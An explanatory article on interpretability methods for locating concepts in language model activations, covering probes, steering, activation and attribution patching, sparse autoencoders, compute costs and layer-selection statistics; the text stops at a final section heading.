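# Choosing which layer or location to search for a concept inside a neural network

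## What can be searched, and why researchers narrow it down

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Much of this research tries to find out whether, and where, a language model represents a concept, such as the truth of a statement or the country a city is in. Researchers look for the concept in the model's activations. These are vectors that the network computes afresh for every input, unlike its weights, which stay fixed after training. A large model produces so many activations for a single sentence that researchers rarely search all of them. They choose a place to look, and a bad choice can make a concept seem absent when it is somewhere else.

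### One sentence in a transformer

Most of the evidence on where to look comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. One example is Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion weights that Meta has made available for download. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions. The model has 32 layers (repeated blocks with the same structure but different weights), with 32 attention heads in each. Its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and its MLP is 14,336 wide. A configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) also lists the size of the vectors each head works with, 128 numbers, and the size of the vocabulary, 128,256 entries.

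Suppose this model receives the unfinished sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of". It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Assume for simplicity that every word is one token, so that there are eight token positions. At each position the model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers that stands for the token. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, and every layer then adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP:

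$$x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x^{l} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x^{l,\mathrm{mid}})$$

Here $x^l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$. The equations leave out a rescaling step before each addition. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same simplification.

The attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and to every earlier one, combines information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream. The model predicts the next word at the last position, "of", and information about the Space Needle can reach that position only through attention heads. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a non-linear function, shrinks the result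 back to 4,096 and adds it to the residual stream. After layer 32, a final step turns the vector at "of" into a score for each of the 128,256 vocabulary entries, and "Seattle" should rank near the top.

A site is one candidate place to search, specified by a layer, a component and a token position. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, an eight-word sentence with one token per word has 8,704 sites. The residual stream and the MLP outputs each account for 256 of these, one per layer at each position, and the attention heads account for the other 8,192. A prompt of a thousand tokens has over a million sites.

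These sites are not independent. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it. So if layer 8 adds information about the city, a researcher may be able to read it at both layer 9 and layer 25, and finding it at layer 25 is weak evidence of where the model computed it.

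The residual stream also has to carry the results of far more neurons than it has dimensions. In the example model, the first 16 layers contain 229,376 MLP neurons (the individual numbers in the wide middle of an MLP), or 56 for every dimension of the stream. Elhage and colleagues expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret for this reason. The residual stream is the most convenient place to look, since everything passes through it, but it is probably also one of the messier ones.

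### Directions, and the tools for finding them

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units that researchers have tried, from whole layers down to single neurons. The single neurons at a site, its 4,096 numbers, are easy to check one at a time, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words and animal names. Concepts often correspond to directions instead. A direction is a line in the space of activations, and a position along it is calculated as a weighted sum of all 4,096 numbers. Some concepts need a subspace, which is several directions taken together. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as a circle, which does not fit on one line.

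Researchers who search for directions rather than individual neurons cannot test every candidate, because a space of 4,096 dimensions contains infinitely many directions. They fit a direction to data instead, normally at a site they have already chosen. The fitting procedure returns the best direction available at that site, however bad it is, so a poor choice of site does not produce an error.

One way to fit a direction is to train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts a concept from activations. For example, a researcher could run a few thousand sentences about landmarks through the model, store the layer 16 residual stream at the last token of each landmark's name, and train the probe to predict which country the landmark is in. High accuracy on new sentences shows that a simple classifier can extract this information from that site.

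Researchers use a steering vector $v$ to change the model's output. They add it to the activation $x$ at a site while the model runs, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations over texts that show the concept and subtract the average over texts that show its opposite.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In a well-known version described by Zhang and colleagues, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". The researcher then restores the original activation at one layer and position, records how much of the probability returns, and repeats this at the next site. The result depends on the pair of inputs, how much of the network is patched, and how the change in behaviour is measured.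 *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies the method to computer code, repeats this caution.

A researcher can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without naming a concept in advance. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, which are directions from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, or 65,536 to 524,288 for the example model. Each SAE is specific to the site it was trained on, so covering a second layer usually means training another SAE.

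The easiest tool to use is the logit lens. It applies the model's final step to an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the words that rank highest. For example, "Seattle" might already rank first at layer 20. The logit lens needs no training or labelled data, but it relies on the middle layers encoding words in the same way as the last ones, which they don't always do. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, but a variant with a learned correction for each layer did.

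### Reading a concept, changing behaviour, showing use

People search for a concept for different reasons. Someone building a monitor for dishonest answers needs to read the concept reliably and may not care what the model does with it. Someone who wants the model to answer more honestly needs to change its behaviour through the concept. Someone who wants to explain the model's output needs to show that the model normally uses the concept to produce it.

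Success at the first aim is weak evidence for the other two. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the example of a probe that seems to locate the object the robot should pick up. If a red mug was the only target in the training data, the probe may have learned only to give the position of the red mug. The paper proposes testing this by shifting the activation until the probe gives a different value, then checking whether the robot's actions change to match.

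Even a probe that has learned the right concept may be detecting something that has no effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers used an SAE to split the activations just before a model's true-or-false answer into features. They ranked the features by how much weight a probe gave them, and again by how strongly the answer responded to small changes in them. Altering features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. A smaller group ranked high in both and influenced both, but a researcher cannot identify this group from the probe's weights alone.

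Narrowing the search can reduce detection accuracy surprisingly little, at least at a fixed layer. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the largest effect on later computation. Steering improved substantially, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe picks up thus lies along directions that have little effect on the rest of the network.

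*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on choosing a layer. It compares three multimodal models. The best layer for a probe ranged from 29% of the way through the network to the very end, depending on the model, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%. In one of the models, MiniCPM-o-4.5, the probe did best at layer 10 and steering at layer 19. Three models is a small sample, and text-only models may behave differently, but researchers who use probe accuracy to pick a steering layer take a risk they could avoid by testing steering directly.

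*Representation Without Control* (2026) treats steering as a stronger causal test than reading, and the two together as stricter than either alone, which seems right. But successful steering shows only that the model responds when someone adds the vector, perhaps at a strength that never occurs naturally. The model may not have relied on that direction before the intervention. Patching comes closer to showing that it did, because the transplanted activation is one the model produced itself on a real input. Zhang and colleagues rate the causal support from such interventions as strong and their cost as high, compared with weak support and medium cost for probes.

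### How one team chose where to look

Researchers often state their choice of site briefly, without giving a reason. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) is a much-cited exception. It describes SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for deception and for security flaws in code. All the features came from a single site, the residual stream halfway through the model.

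The team's first reason for choosing the residual stream was that it is narrower than the MLP layer, so an SAE on it takes less computing power to train and run. Anthropic has not published the dimensions of Claude 3 Sonnet, but in the example model the MLP layer is 3.5 times as wide as the residual stream. Searching more layers also takes more computing power, and Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more than training the model did.

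They also hoped to reduce what they called cross-layer superposition, in which a network spreads one feature over several layers. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so the pieces of a feature should come together there, except for any that later layers have yet to add.

Both arguments support searching the residual stream, and the compute needed to cover every layer is a reason to search only a few, but none of this favours the middle of the network over any other depth. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they thought it was likely to contain "interesting, abstract features", and they pointed to earlier work, including Anthropic's own study of an eight-layer model.

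Another common argument for a narrow search, which the team did not make, is that it should produce fewer false findings. The more sites and dimensions a researcher tries, the greater the chance that one of them scores well by luck.

The team had to make the 2024 decision before much of the evidence on layer choice existed. But the team's reasons are still in use, and the following sections test each of them, along with the argument about false findings.

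Not everyone narrows the search to the same degree. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers on finding concepts in a model's activations and using them to control its behaviour. They list the layer, the component and the token position as choices that a researcher has to make when collecting activations:

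| Choice | Usual options |
|---|---|
| Layer | All layers, or only those where the researcher expects the concept |
| Component | Residual stream, attention heads, or the output of the attention or MLP part |
| Token position | The last token, all tokens, or the tokens that mention the concept |

Wehner and colleagues say that restricting the layers saves computation, but also that researchers commonly collect activations from every layer and compute a separate direction for each. This is practical when a direction is just the difference between two averages. Training an SAE for every layer takes much more work, which may be why the Anthropic team settled on one layer. Researchers face the same choices when they intervene. Some methods steer at a single layer and others at many or all of them, and some add the vector at every token while others add it only at the end of the prompt.

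## Counting the computing cost of a wider search

How much computing a wider search takes depends mainly on whether each extra site needs its own run of the model. Reading activations needs no extra runs, because a single forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) produces the activations at every layer. Patching and steering need a separate run for each site, because changing one site changes what the model computes afterwards.

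### Reading activations at many layers

Suppose a researcher wants to train probes on Llama 3.1 8B, the example model, and saves the residual stream for 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens each. In 16-bit format every number takes two bytes, so one vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8,192 bytes. The total depends on how much the researcher keeps:

| What the researcher saves | Size |
|---|---|
| All 32 layers, all positions | 524 GB |
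| One layer, all positions | 16.4 GB |
| All 32 layers, last token only | 2.6 GB |
| One layer, last token only | 82 MB |

Keeping one position instead of 200 saves far more space than keeping one layer instead of 32. A researcher short of space should therefore cut positions before layers, provided the concept is still readable at the positions that remain. Someone who only wants the difference between two averages can add each activation to a running total for its group and then discard it.

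Saving computation is a weak reason to train a probe at only one layer. Searching every layer means training 32 linear probes instead of one, but this adds little because a probe for a yes-or-no concept has about 4,096 weights, while the model that produced the data has eight billion. Choosing layer 16 in advance lets the researcher stop each forward pass halfway, but that only halves the computation.

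### Patching and steering at many sites

Activation patching needs a new forward pass for every site and every pair of prompts. To patch the residual stream at 32 layers and 20 token positions for 100 pairs, a researcher needs 32 × 20 × 100 = 64,000 forward passes. Each prompt is only 20 tokens long, so the model processes 1.28 million tokens in total, fewer than the two million in the probing example.

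The number of passes grows quickly as the components get smaller. Patching each of the 32 attention heads in every layer separately takes about two million passes, and patching each MLP neuron takes 918 million. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion neuron sites for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. The paper also notes that patching larger components on short prompts, as researchers often do, poses no performance problem. So the compute required can justify leaving out individual neurons, but it rarely justifies leaving out layers of the residual stream.

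Steering takes more computation per site, since the researcher usually has to generate whole answers and grade them. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards 20 concepts, such as humour and flattery. For each combination of layer and strength, they generated 100 answers of up to 256 tokens. Another language model graded each answer on its coherence and how strongly it expressed the concept.

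With nine strengths, a full sweep of the example model would take 32 × 9 × 100 = 28,800 answers. Robertson and colleagues took about four minutes to generate 100 answers with Gemma 3 27B on one high-end GPU and half a minute to grade them. At that pace, the sweep would take nearly 22 hours for one concept and 18 days for 20 concepts. A smaller model would probably be somewhat faster, but the time needed here is a good reason not to test every combination.

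### Listing sites and fitting directions

Both of these sweeps are exhaustive searches, in which the researcher lists the candidates, tests each one and ranks the results. Mueller and colleagues recommend this method for finite sets such as layers, heads or neurons. It doesn't require a hypothesis about how the model performs the task, but the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

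Some finite sets are too large to search exhaustively. The 4,096 numbers at one site form $2^{4096}$ possible groups, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Researchers can't list every direction either, so they optimise instead, adjusting a direction step by step until some score stops improving. Mueller and colleagues warn that random elements in this process can affect the result.

Most searches for a concept combine the two approaches by listing the sites and fitting a direction or subspace at each. The total compute is therefore the number of sites multiplied by the compute for one fit. Mueller and colleagues observe that models have few enough layers for even slow methods to cover them all. That holds for linear probes. Covering every layer is harder with distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace by patching it repeatedly and so has to run the model throughout training. With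 sparse autoencoders it can be infeasible, as the Anthropic team's estimate for Claude 3 Sonnet suggests.

### Estimating patching effects from a gradient

There is a much cheaper way to approximate activation patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a method that estimates the effect of every patch from a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each activation changed very slightly. Take the prompt about the Space Needle and a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Let $a$ be the activation at some site on the first prompt, $a'$ the activation at the same site on the second, and $M$ the log probability of "Seattle". The estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $a'$ is

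$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

The researcher runs the model once on each prompt in a pair to obtain $a$ and $a'$, then runs one backward pass to compute the gradient at every site. For 100 pairs this takes 200 forward and 100 backward passes, compared with 64,000 forward passes for exact patching. Adding estimates for every head and neuron requires no more passes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the same idea to the connections between components, again with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair.

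The formula assumes that the output changes linearly as the activation moves from $a$ to $a'$. Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which this assumption makes the formula miss important sites.

One involves saturated attention. An attention head turns scores into weights that add up to 1, and once a token has nearly all the weight, small changes to its score make almost no difference. Suppose there are two tokens and the first scores 10 points higher, which gives it a weight of 0.99995. If a patch lowers its score to 2 points below the other's, its weight falls to 0.12. But the gradient at the starting point is so small that the formula predicts a fall of about 0.0005.

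The other is cancellation, which occurs when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −9.9 and reduces the estimated total to +0.1.

Kramár and colleagues proposed a corrected version, AtP\*. To correct for saturation, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This adds less than two forward passes per pair. To correct for cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. In the example model this adds 32 backward passes per pair, which makes AtP\* much slower than the plain method but still much faster than patching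 every head.

The second remedy is not always worth the extra computation. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, so averaging over many prompt pairs already reduces the problem. With many pairs, Kramár and colleagues recommend only the attention correction for heads and the plain method for neurons. Their evidence comes from Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights.

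### How far to trust the estimates

The errors can be large. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with exact patching in several models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. For Llama, this error was about 20% on two tasks, identifying the right person in a sentence and comparing numbers, but 53% on factual recall. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimate, so checking only the top ten estimates would have missed it.

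Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. They concluded that corrections based on the patched component alone are incomplete, but they did not include AtP\* in their main comparison. Their own correction adds a term for the curvature of the network's response. A five-step version reduced the error on Llama to 3.5% and 6.5% on the two easier tasks, but only to 49% on factual recall.

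This correction also gives up much of the speed. By Zhang and Wang's count, even the simplest version takes two backward passes per head and prompt, whereas exact patching takes one forward pass. Integrated gradients, another way to refine the estimates, needs far more compute than the correction, which they put at about 25 GPU-days per task for models of this size. But a researcher who doubts the estimate for a particular head would usually do better to patch that head exactly.

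There is less evidence on how accurate attribution patching's gradient estimates are for the residual stream, where many searches take place. Kramár and colleagues studied heads and neurons, and were less sure the estimates would work for whole layers, since larger patches may have effects that are less linear. One suspected cause of inaccuracy was layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each component. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from GPT-2 models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate. The lack of evidence matters less because the residual stream has few enough sites for exact patching.

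The accuracy of gradient estimates also varies between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the estimates for GR00T N1.7 had a correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects. For π0.5, the gradient method predicted a large positive effect for changes to direction words, but exact patching gave a negative one. Researchers who move to a new model should patch a sample of sites exactly before relying on the estimates.

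### Cheaper schedules

The standard compromise is to screen all the sites with attribution patching and then run exact patching on the highest-ranked ones. In the example model, 1,024 heads at 20 positions make 20,480 sites. Screening them on 100 pairs takes 300 passes, and exact patching of the top 200 takes another 20,000. The total is about 1% of the two million passes needed to patch every site.

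The exact test removes false positives, but it cannot recover a site that the screen ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining sites to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect the screen could have missed. This calculation is worth adding when the researcher wants to claim that no other site matters.

The number of sites that need exact testing depends on the task. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) studied individual MLP layers of Gemma 2 9B, each with 14,336 neurons. To reduce the overall error to 1%, they had to patch only 32 neurons per layer on a grammar task, but 5,664 on factual recall.

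They also found that, on a single prompt, many of the estimates err in the same direction, so a researcher can patch a small representative sample, take the median error and add it to every estimate not yet checked. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction is much more useful for measuring the size of each effect than for deciding where to look.

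A researcher can also start with groups of sites. For a single prompt pair and position, patching all the heads in each layer together takes 32 passes, one per layer. Testing the heads of the four most important layers individually takes another 128, for a total of 160 instead of 1,024. Kramár and colleagues recommend this kind of search for single prompt pairs when gradient estimates are unsuitable. It assumes that effects roughly add up, so a layer with two strong heads that have opposite effects may look unimportant.

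Steering sweeps can go from coarse to fine in a similar way. Robertson and colleagues first tested every fifth layer at three strengths. In the example model, that is seven layers and 21 combinations. The researcher could then test the best layer and two neighbours on each side at all nine strengths, which adds 45 combinations. All 66 would take about five hours, instead of 22 for the full sweep. However, this search can miss a narrow peak between the layers tested in the first round. Robertson and colleagues found that steering works over a broad range of layers and strengths for some concepts, while for others a small change to either makes the result much worse.

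Letting an optimiser choose each combination based on the results of earlier ones worked better. On Gemma 3 27B, it overtook the coarse grid within about 15 trials on average, although the grid contained 39 combinations. Part of the advantage may come from the optimiser having nine strengths to choose from, while the grid had only three. Ranking the layers beforehand by the geometry of their activations made the search even faster.

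The table compares how much computation each search takes on the example model. The patching rows assume 100 prompt pairs with 20 token positions each, and the steering rows cover one concept.

| Method | What a wider search adds | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes at all layers | One small fit per site | 10,000 forward passes; 2.6 GB for the last token |
| Exact patching of the residual stream | One forward pass per site and pair | 64,000 forward passes |
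| Exact patching of attention heads | One forward pass per site and pair | 2,048,000 forward passes |
| Attribution patching | No extra passes | 200 forward and 100 backward passes |
| AtP\* | No extra passes for more sites; one backward pass per layer and pair | Up to 400 forward and 3,300 backward passes |
| Attribution patching of all heads, then exact patching of the top 200 sites | One forward pass per pair for each site tested exactly | About 20,300 passes |
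| Full steering sweep | 100 graded answers per layer and strength | 28,800 answers; about 22 hours |
| Steering at every fifth layer, then near the best | 100 graded answers per combination tested | 6,600 answers; about 5 hours |
| Distributed alignment search | One training run through the model per site | 32 runs to cover every layer at one position |
| Sparse autoencoders | Usually one large training run per layer | 32 runs to cover every layer |

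## How a larger search produces false findings, and how to check for them

The better argument for a narrow search is statistical, since saving compute is rarely a good enough reason to probe only one layer. Extra dimensions let a probe fit its training data whether or not the concept is there. Searching more layers also gives the researcher more scores to choose from, and the highest is partly due to luck.

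### Why a probe can fit random labels

A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept splits the space of activations with a flat boundary and outputs "yes" on one side of it. In two dimensions, the boundary is a straight line. The four corners of a square can be labelled "yes" or "no" in 16 ways, and a line can produce 14 of them. The two exceptions label one pair of diagonally opposite corners "yes" and the other pair "no". With only three of the corners, a line can produce all eight labellings.

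In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how this count depends on the number of points $m$ and the number of dimensions $n$. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives a version for boundaries that can lie anywhere in the space:

$$C(m,n) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m-1}{i}$$

The count is exact for points in general position, meaning no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. For other points it is an upper limit. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the corresponding formula for boundaries through the origin, where the sum stops at $n-1$.

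There are $2^m$ possible labellings, and the formula gives exactly $2^m$ when $m$ is at most $n+1$. The residual stream of the example model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 activations in general position. Joining the residual streams of all 32 layers into one vector gives 131,072 dimensions and raises the limit to 131,073 activations.

A probe can often fit random labels well above this limit. According to the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a linear classifier can separate, on average, twice as many randomly labelled points as there are dimensions. For one layer of the example model, that is about 8,200 points.

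Real activations may be harder to separate than these figures suggest. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) notes that points drawn from a normal distribution that varies in every direction are in general position with probability one, but activations have more structure and may not be. For example, no probe can separate two identical activations with different labels. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) confirms that when points are not in general position, fewer labellings are separable and the exact number is harder to determine.

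Most probing datasets are small enough for overfitting to be a serious problem. A researcher with 3,000 labelled sentences could replace the labels with coin tosses and probably still train a probe to 100% accuracy on those sentences. Training accuracy is therefore no evidence that a layer represents the concept.

### Held-out data, penalties and fewer dimensions

The basic remedy is to test the probe on examples that were not in its training data. A probe that has memorised coin tosses will score about 50% on new ones. But the test set must not share anything with the training set that the probe could memorise, and this may include more than the individual examples.

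Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, encountered this problem when they probed for facts about spelling, such as the most frequent letter in a word. At first they randomly split examples drawn from about 100 words, so the same word could appear in both training and test data. The probe on Qwen3-8B reached its peak accuracy of 1.000 at layer 2. When they kept the test words out of training, accuracy fell to 0.358, barely above the 0.309 from always guessing the most common answer.

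That second result was misleading too, because only about 26 words remained to train on. With a vocabulary of 6,000 words and the same strict split, the probe reached 0.845, compared with 0.256 for guessing. Other parts of the setup also changed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of vocabulary size. But they show how a careless split can produce a perfect score and lead researchers to select a layer based on it.

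A second defence is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights during training. This makes the probe less likely to rely on directions that help with only a few examples. Linear probes need regularisation too. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes to identify parts of speech in German from the activations of BERT, an older language model. They found that the gap between training and test performance grew as the penalty was weakened.

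The researcher can also reduce the activations to a few dimensions before training the probe. By Cover's formula, a probe in five dimensions can fit only about 3 in $10^{51}$ of the possible labellings of 200 points, so a perfect fit would be very strong evidence, provided the researcher picked the five dimensions without using those labels.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) picked dimensions using labels from the training questions only. They probed 11 models for whether an answer was correct. They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every model did best with two to eight dimensions. GPT-2's AUROC fell from 0.758 with three dimensions to 0.621 with 32, while that of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell only from a peak of 0.951 to 0.939.

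Fewer dimensions also helped when Cho and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on others. For Qwen2-7B, using five dimensions instead of all 3,584 raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64 on science questions, from 0.47 to 0.61 on common-sense questions, and from 0.69 to 0.79 on fact-checking.

The choice of layer affected the score much more than the number of dimensions did. In the model where every combination of the two was tested, a five-dimensional probe scored 0.52 at layer 0 and 0.92 at layer 23, where a one-dimensional probe scored 0.86. A researcher who narrows the search to avoid false findings should therefore cut dimensions before layers.

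### Control tasks and inductive bias

A good score on new examples can still reflect what the probe learned from its labels more than what the model represents. To measure this for a probe that identifies parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, then trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The language model could not have learned the tags, so they attributed success on this control task to the probe.

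A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. This is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposed a weakness in this argument. The paper's own probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 percentage points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst method in the comparison by selectivity, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. Activations usually contain information about which word the model is reading, so a probe can use the word to look up its random tag. A high control score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the probe is too powerful.

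More recent control tasks test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat this control by 0.284 AUROC on average, so they were detecting more than position.

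A layer sweep should include a control at every layer. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a running count was odd or even reached at least 0.9997 accuracy, while control probes trained with shuffled labels stayed between 0.498 and 0.502 and showed no pattern across layers. If the control curve rises and falls with the real one, the real curve's peak may have little to do with the concept.

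Immer and colleagues took a more general approach. They argued that probing should measure the inductive bias of a representation, meaning how far it favours the right answers to a task before the probe sees any labels. Their measure is the Bayesian evidence:

$$p(\pi \mid h, P) = \int p(\pi \mid f)\, p(f \mid h, P)\, df$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the labels, $h$ for the activations, $P$ for the type of probe and the strength of its penalty, and $f$ for the probe's outputs. The evidence is the probability of the true labels, averaged over everything this type of probe could have learned.

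This average penalises flexibility. Ten sentences have 1,024 possible labellings, and a probe with 4,096 dimensions can produce all of them. If it favours none, the true labelling gets a probability of 1/1,024. By Cover's formula, a probe limited to one direction can produce only 20 labellings. If the true labelling is among them, its probability is 1/20. If it isn't, the evidence is very low because the restriction excludes the true labelling.

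The same trade-off applies to narrowing a search by layer or component. The researcher needs less data to recognise the concept if the narrower search still includes its location, but will miss the concept otherwise.

Immer and colleagues compared a trained model's activations with random vectors on 28 tasks and never found that the random vectors had the better inductive bias, although some earlier studies had found that random vectors did as well as the activations. They also found that the best probe for tasks about single words was usually nonlinear. When they gave each weight of a linear probe its own penalty, many weights shrank to almost zero, which suggests that the probes needed only part of each activation.

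Voita and Titov had proposed a closely related measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). It is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Immer and colleagues consider the two measures equivalent for probabilistic probes. Either could in principle be used to compare layers, but most layer sweeps use accuracy or AUROC, which are easier to compute and explain.

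### Picking the best of many layers

Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers and that every probe has a true accuracy of 0.80. The researcher tests them on 200 sentences. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

Some layers will score above 0.80 by luck and others below. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of 32 scores would on average be about 2.07 standard errors (0.06) too high. The researcher would report an accuracy of 0.86 for the best layer, although no layer was better than any other.

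In practice the errors are not independent. The researcher tests every layer on the same 200 sentences, and neighbouring layers have similar activations because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If the probe at layer 15 misclassifies a sentence, the probe at layer 16 probably will too. If the errors at every pair of layers have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.9 it falls from 0.06 to just under 0.02. Using ten times as many test sentences has the same effect.

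Real differences between layers reduce the excess further, because a layer with a true accuracy of 0.60 has almost no chance of scoring highest. The excess also grows slowly with the number of sites. Testing all 1,024 attention heads instead of 32 layers would raise it from 0.06 to about 0.09, again assuming independent errors and equal accuracy.

### How large the effect is in practice

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect in models that process EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They compared the highest test score at any layer with the test score at the layer that did best on separate validation data. They did this in 36 cases, using six models, each both trained and untrained, on three datasets. The highest test score exceeded the score at the validation-chosen layer by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst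 case.

Whether the researchers picked layers by test score or validation score changed some conclusions about where the information was. In nine of the 36 cases, a middle layer picked by test score appeared to beat the model's final output, but one picked by validation score did worse than the output. For one model, the middle layer's result went from 0.006 above the output's to 0.139 below it.

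Most of the difference came from one dataset, as the averages of the published figures show:

| Dataset | Test data | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| APAVA (Alzheimer's disease) | 159 recordings from four people | 0.075 |
| BCI IV 2a (imagined movement) | 1,152 recordings from two people | 0.016 |
| Lee2019 (imagined movement) | 2,600 recordings | 0.011 |

The Alzheimer's dataset has few recordings, and all recordings from one person share the same diagnosis, so the test set in effect has four independent cases. In the movement datasets, each person produces examples of every class, so the recordings provide more information. The differences also overstate the role of luck somewhat, because they include cases where the layer chosen using the validation data really was worse.

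Acharya and colleagues found much less inflation in language models. They compared 12 layers in each of 16 models, with about 800 examples per task. Choosing the best layer on the same data used to score it, rather than on other parts of the data, raised the score by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. If the 12 layers were independent and all had a true accuracy of 0.80, the expected increase would be about 0.023. The researchers note that the probes used to choose a layer had seen some of the test data in training, so the true increases may be a little larger.

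Cho and colleagues' paper appears to show that selection has almost no effect. Their fully separated test gave a score 0.005 lower than the standard one for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 higher for GPT-2 Large. The main text describes this as a test of choosing both the layer and the number of dimensions, but the appendix describes a search over dimensions only, compared with a fixed choice of eight. The result is therefore weak evidence about layer selection. GPT-2 Large may have scored higher because eight dimensions was not the best choice for that model.

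For a language model with a dozen or more layers and at least several hundred independent test examples, it seems reasonable to expect the search to inflate a probe's score by 0.02 or less. That would not matter for a probe that scores 0.95 when guessing gives 0.50, but it matters a great deal for a claim that layer 14 is better than layer 18, because such differences are often no larger than 0.02.

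### Checking a layer sweep

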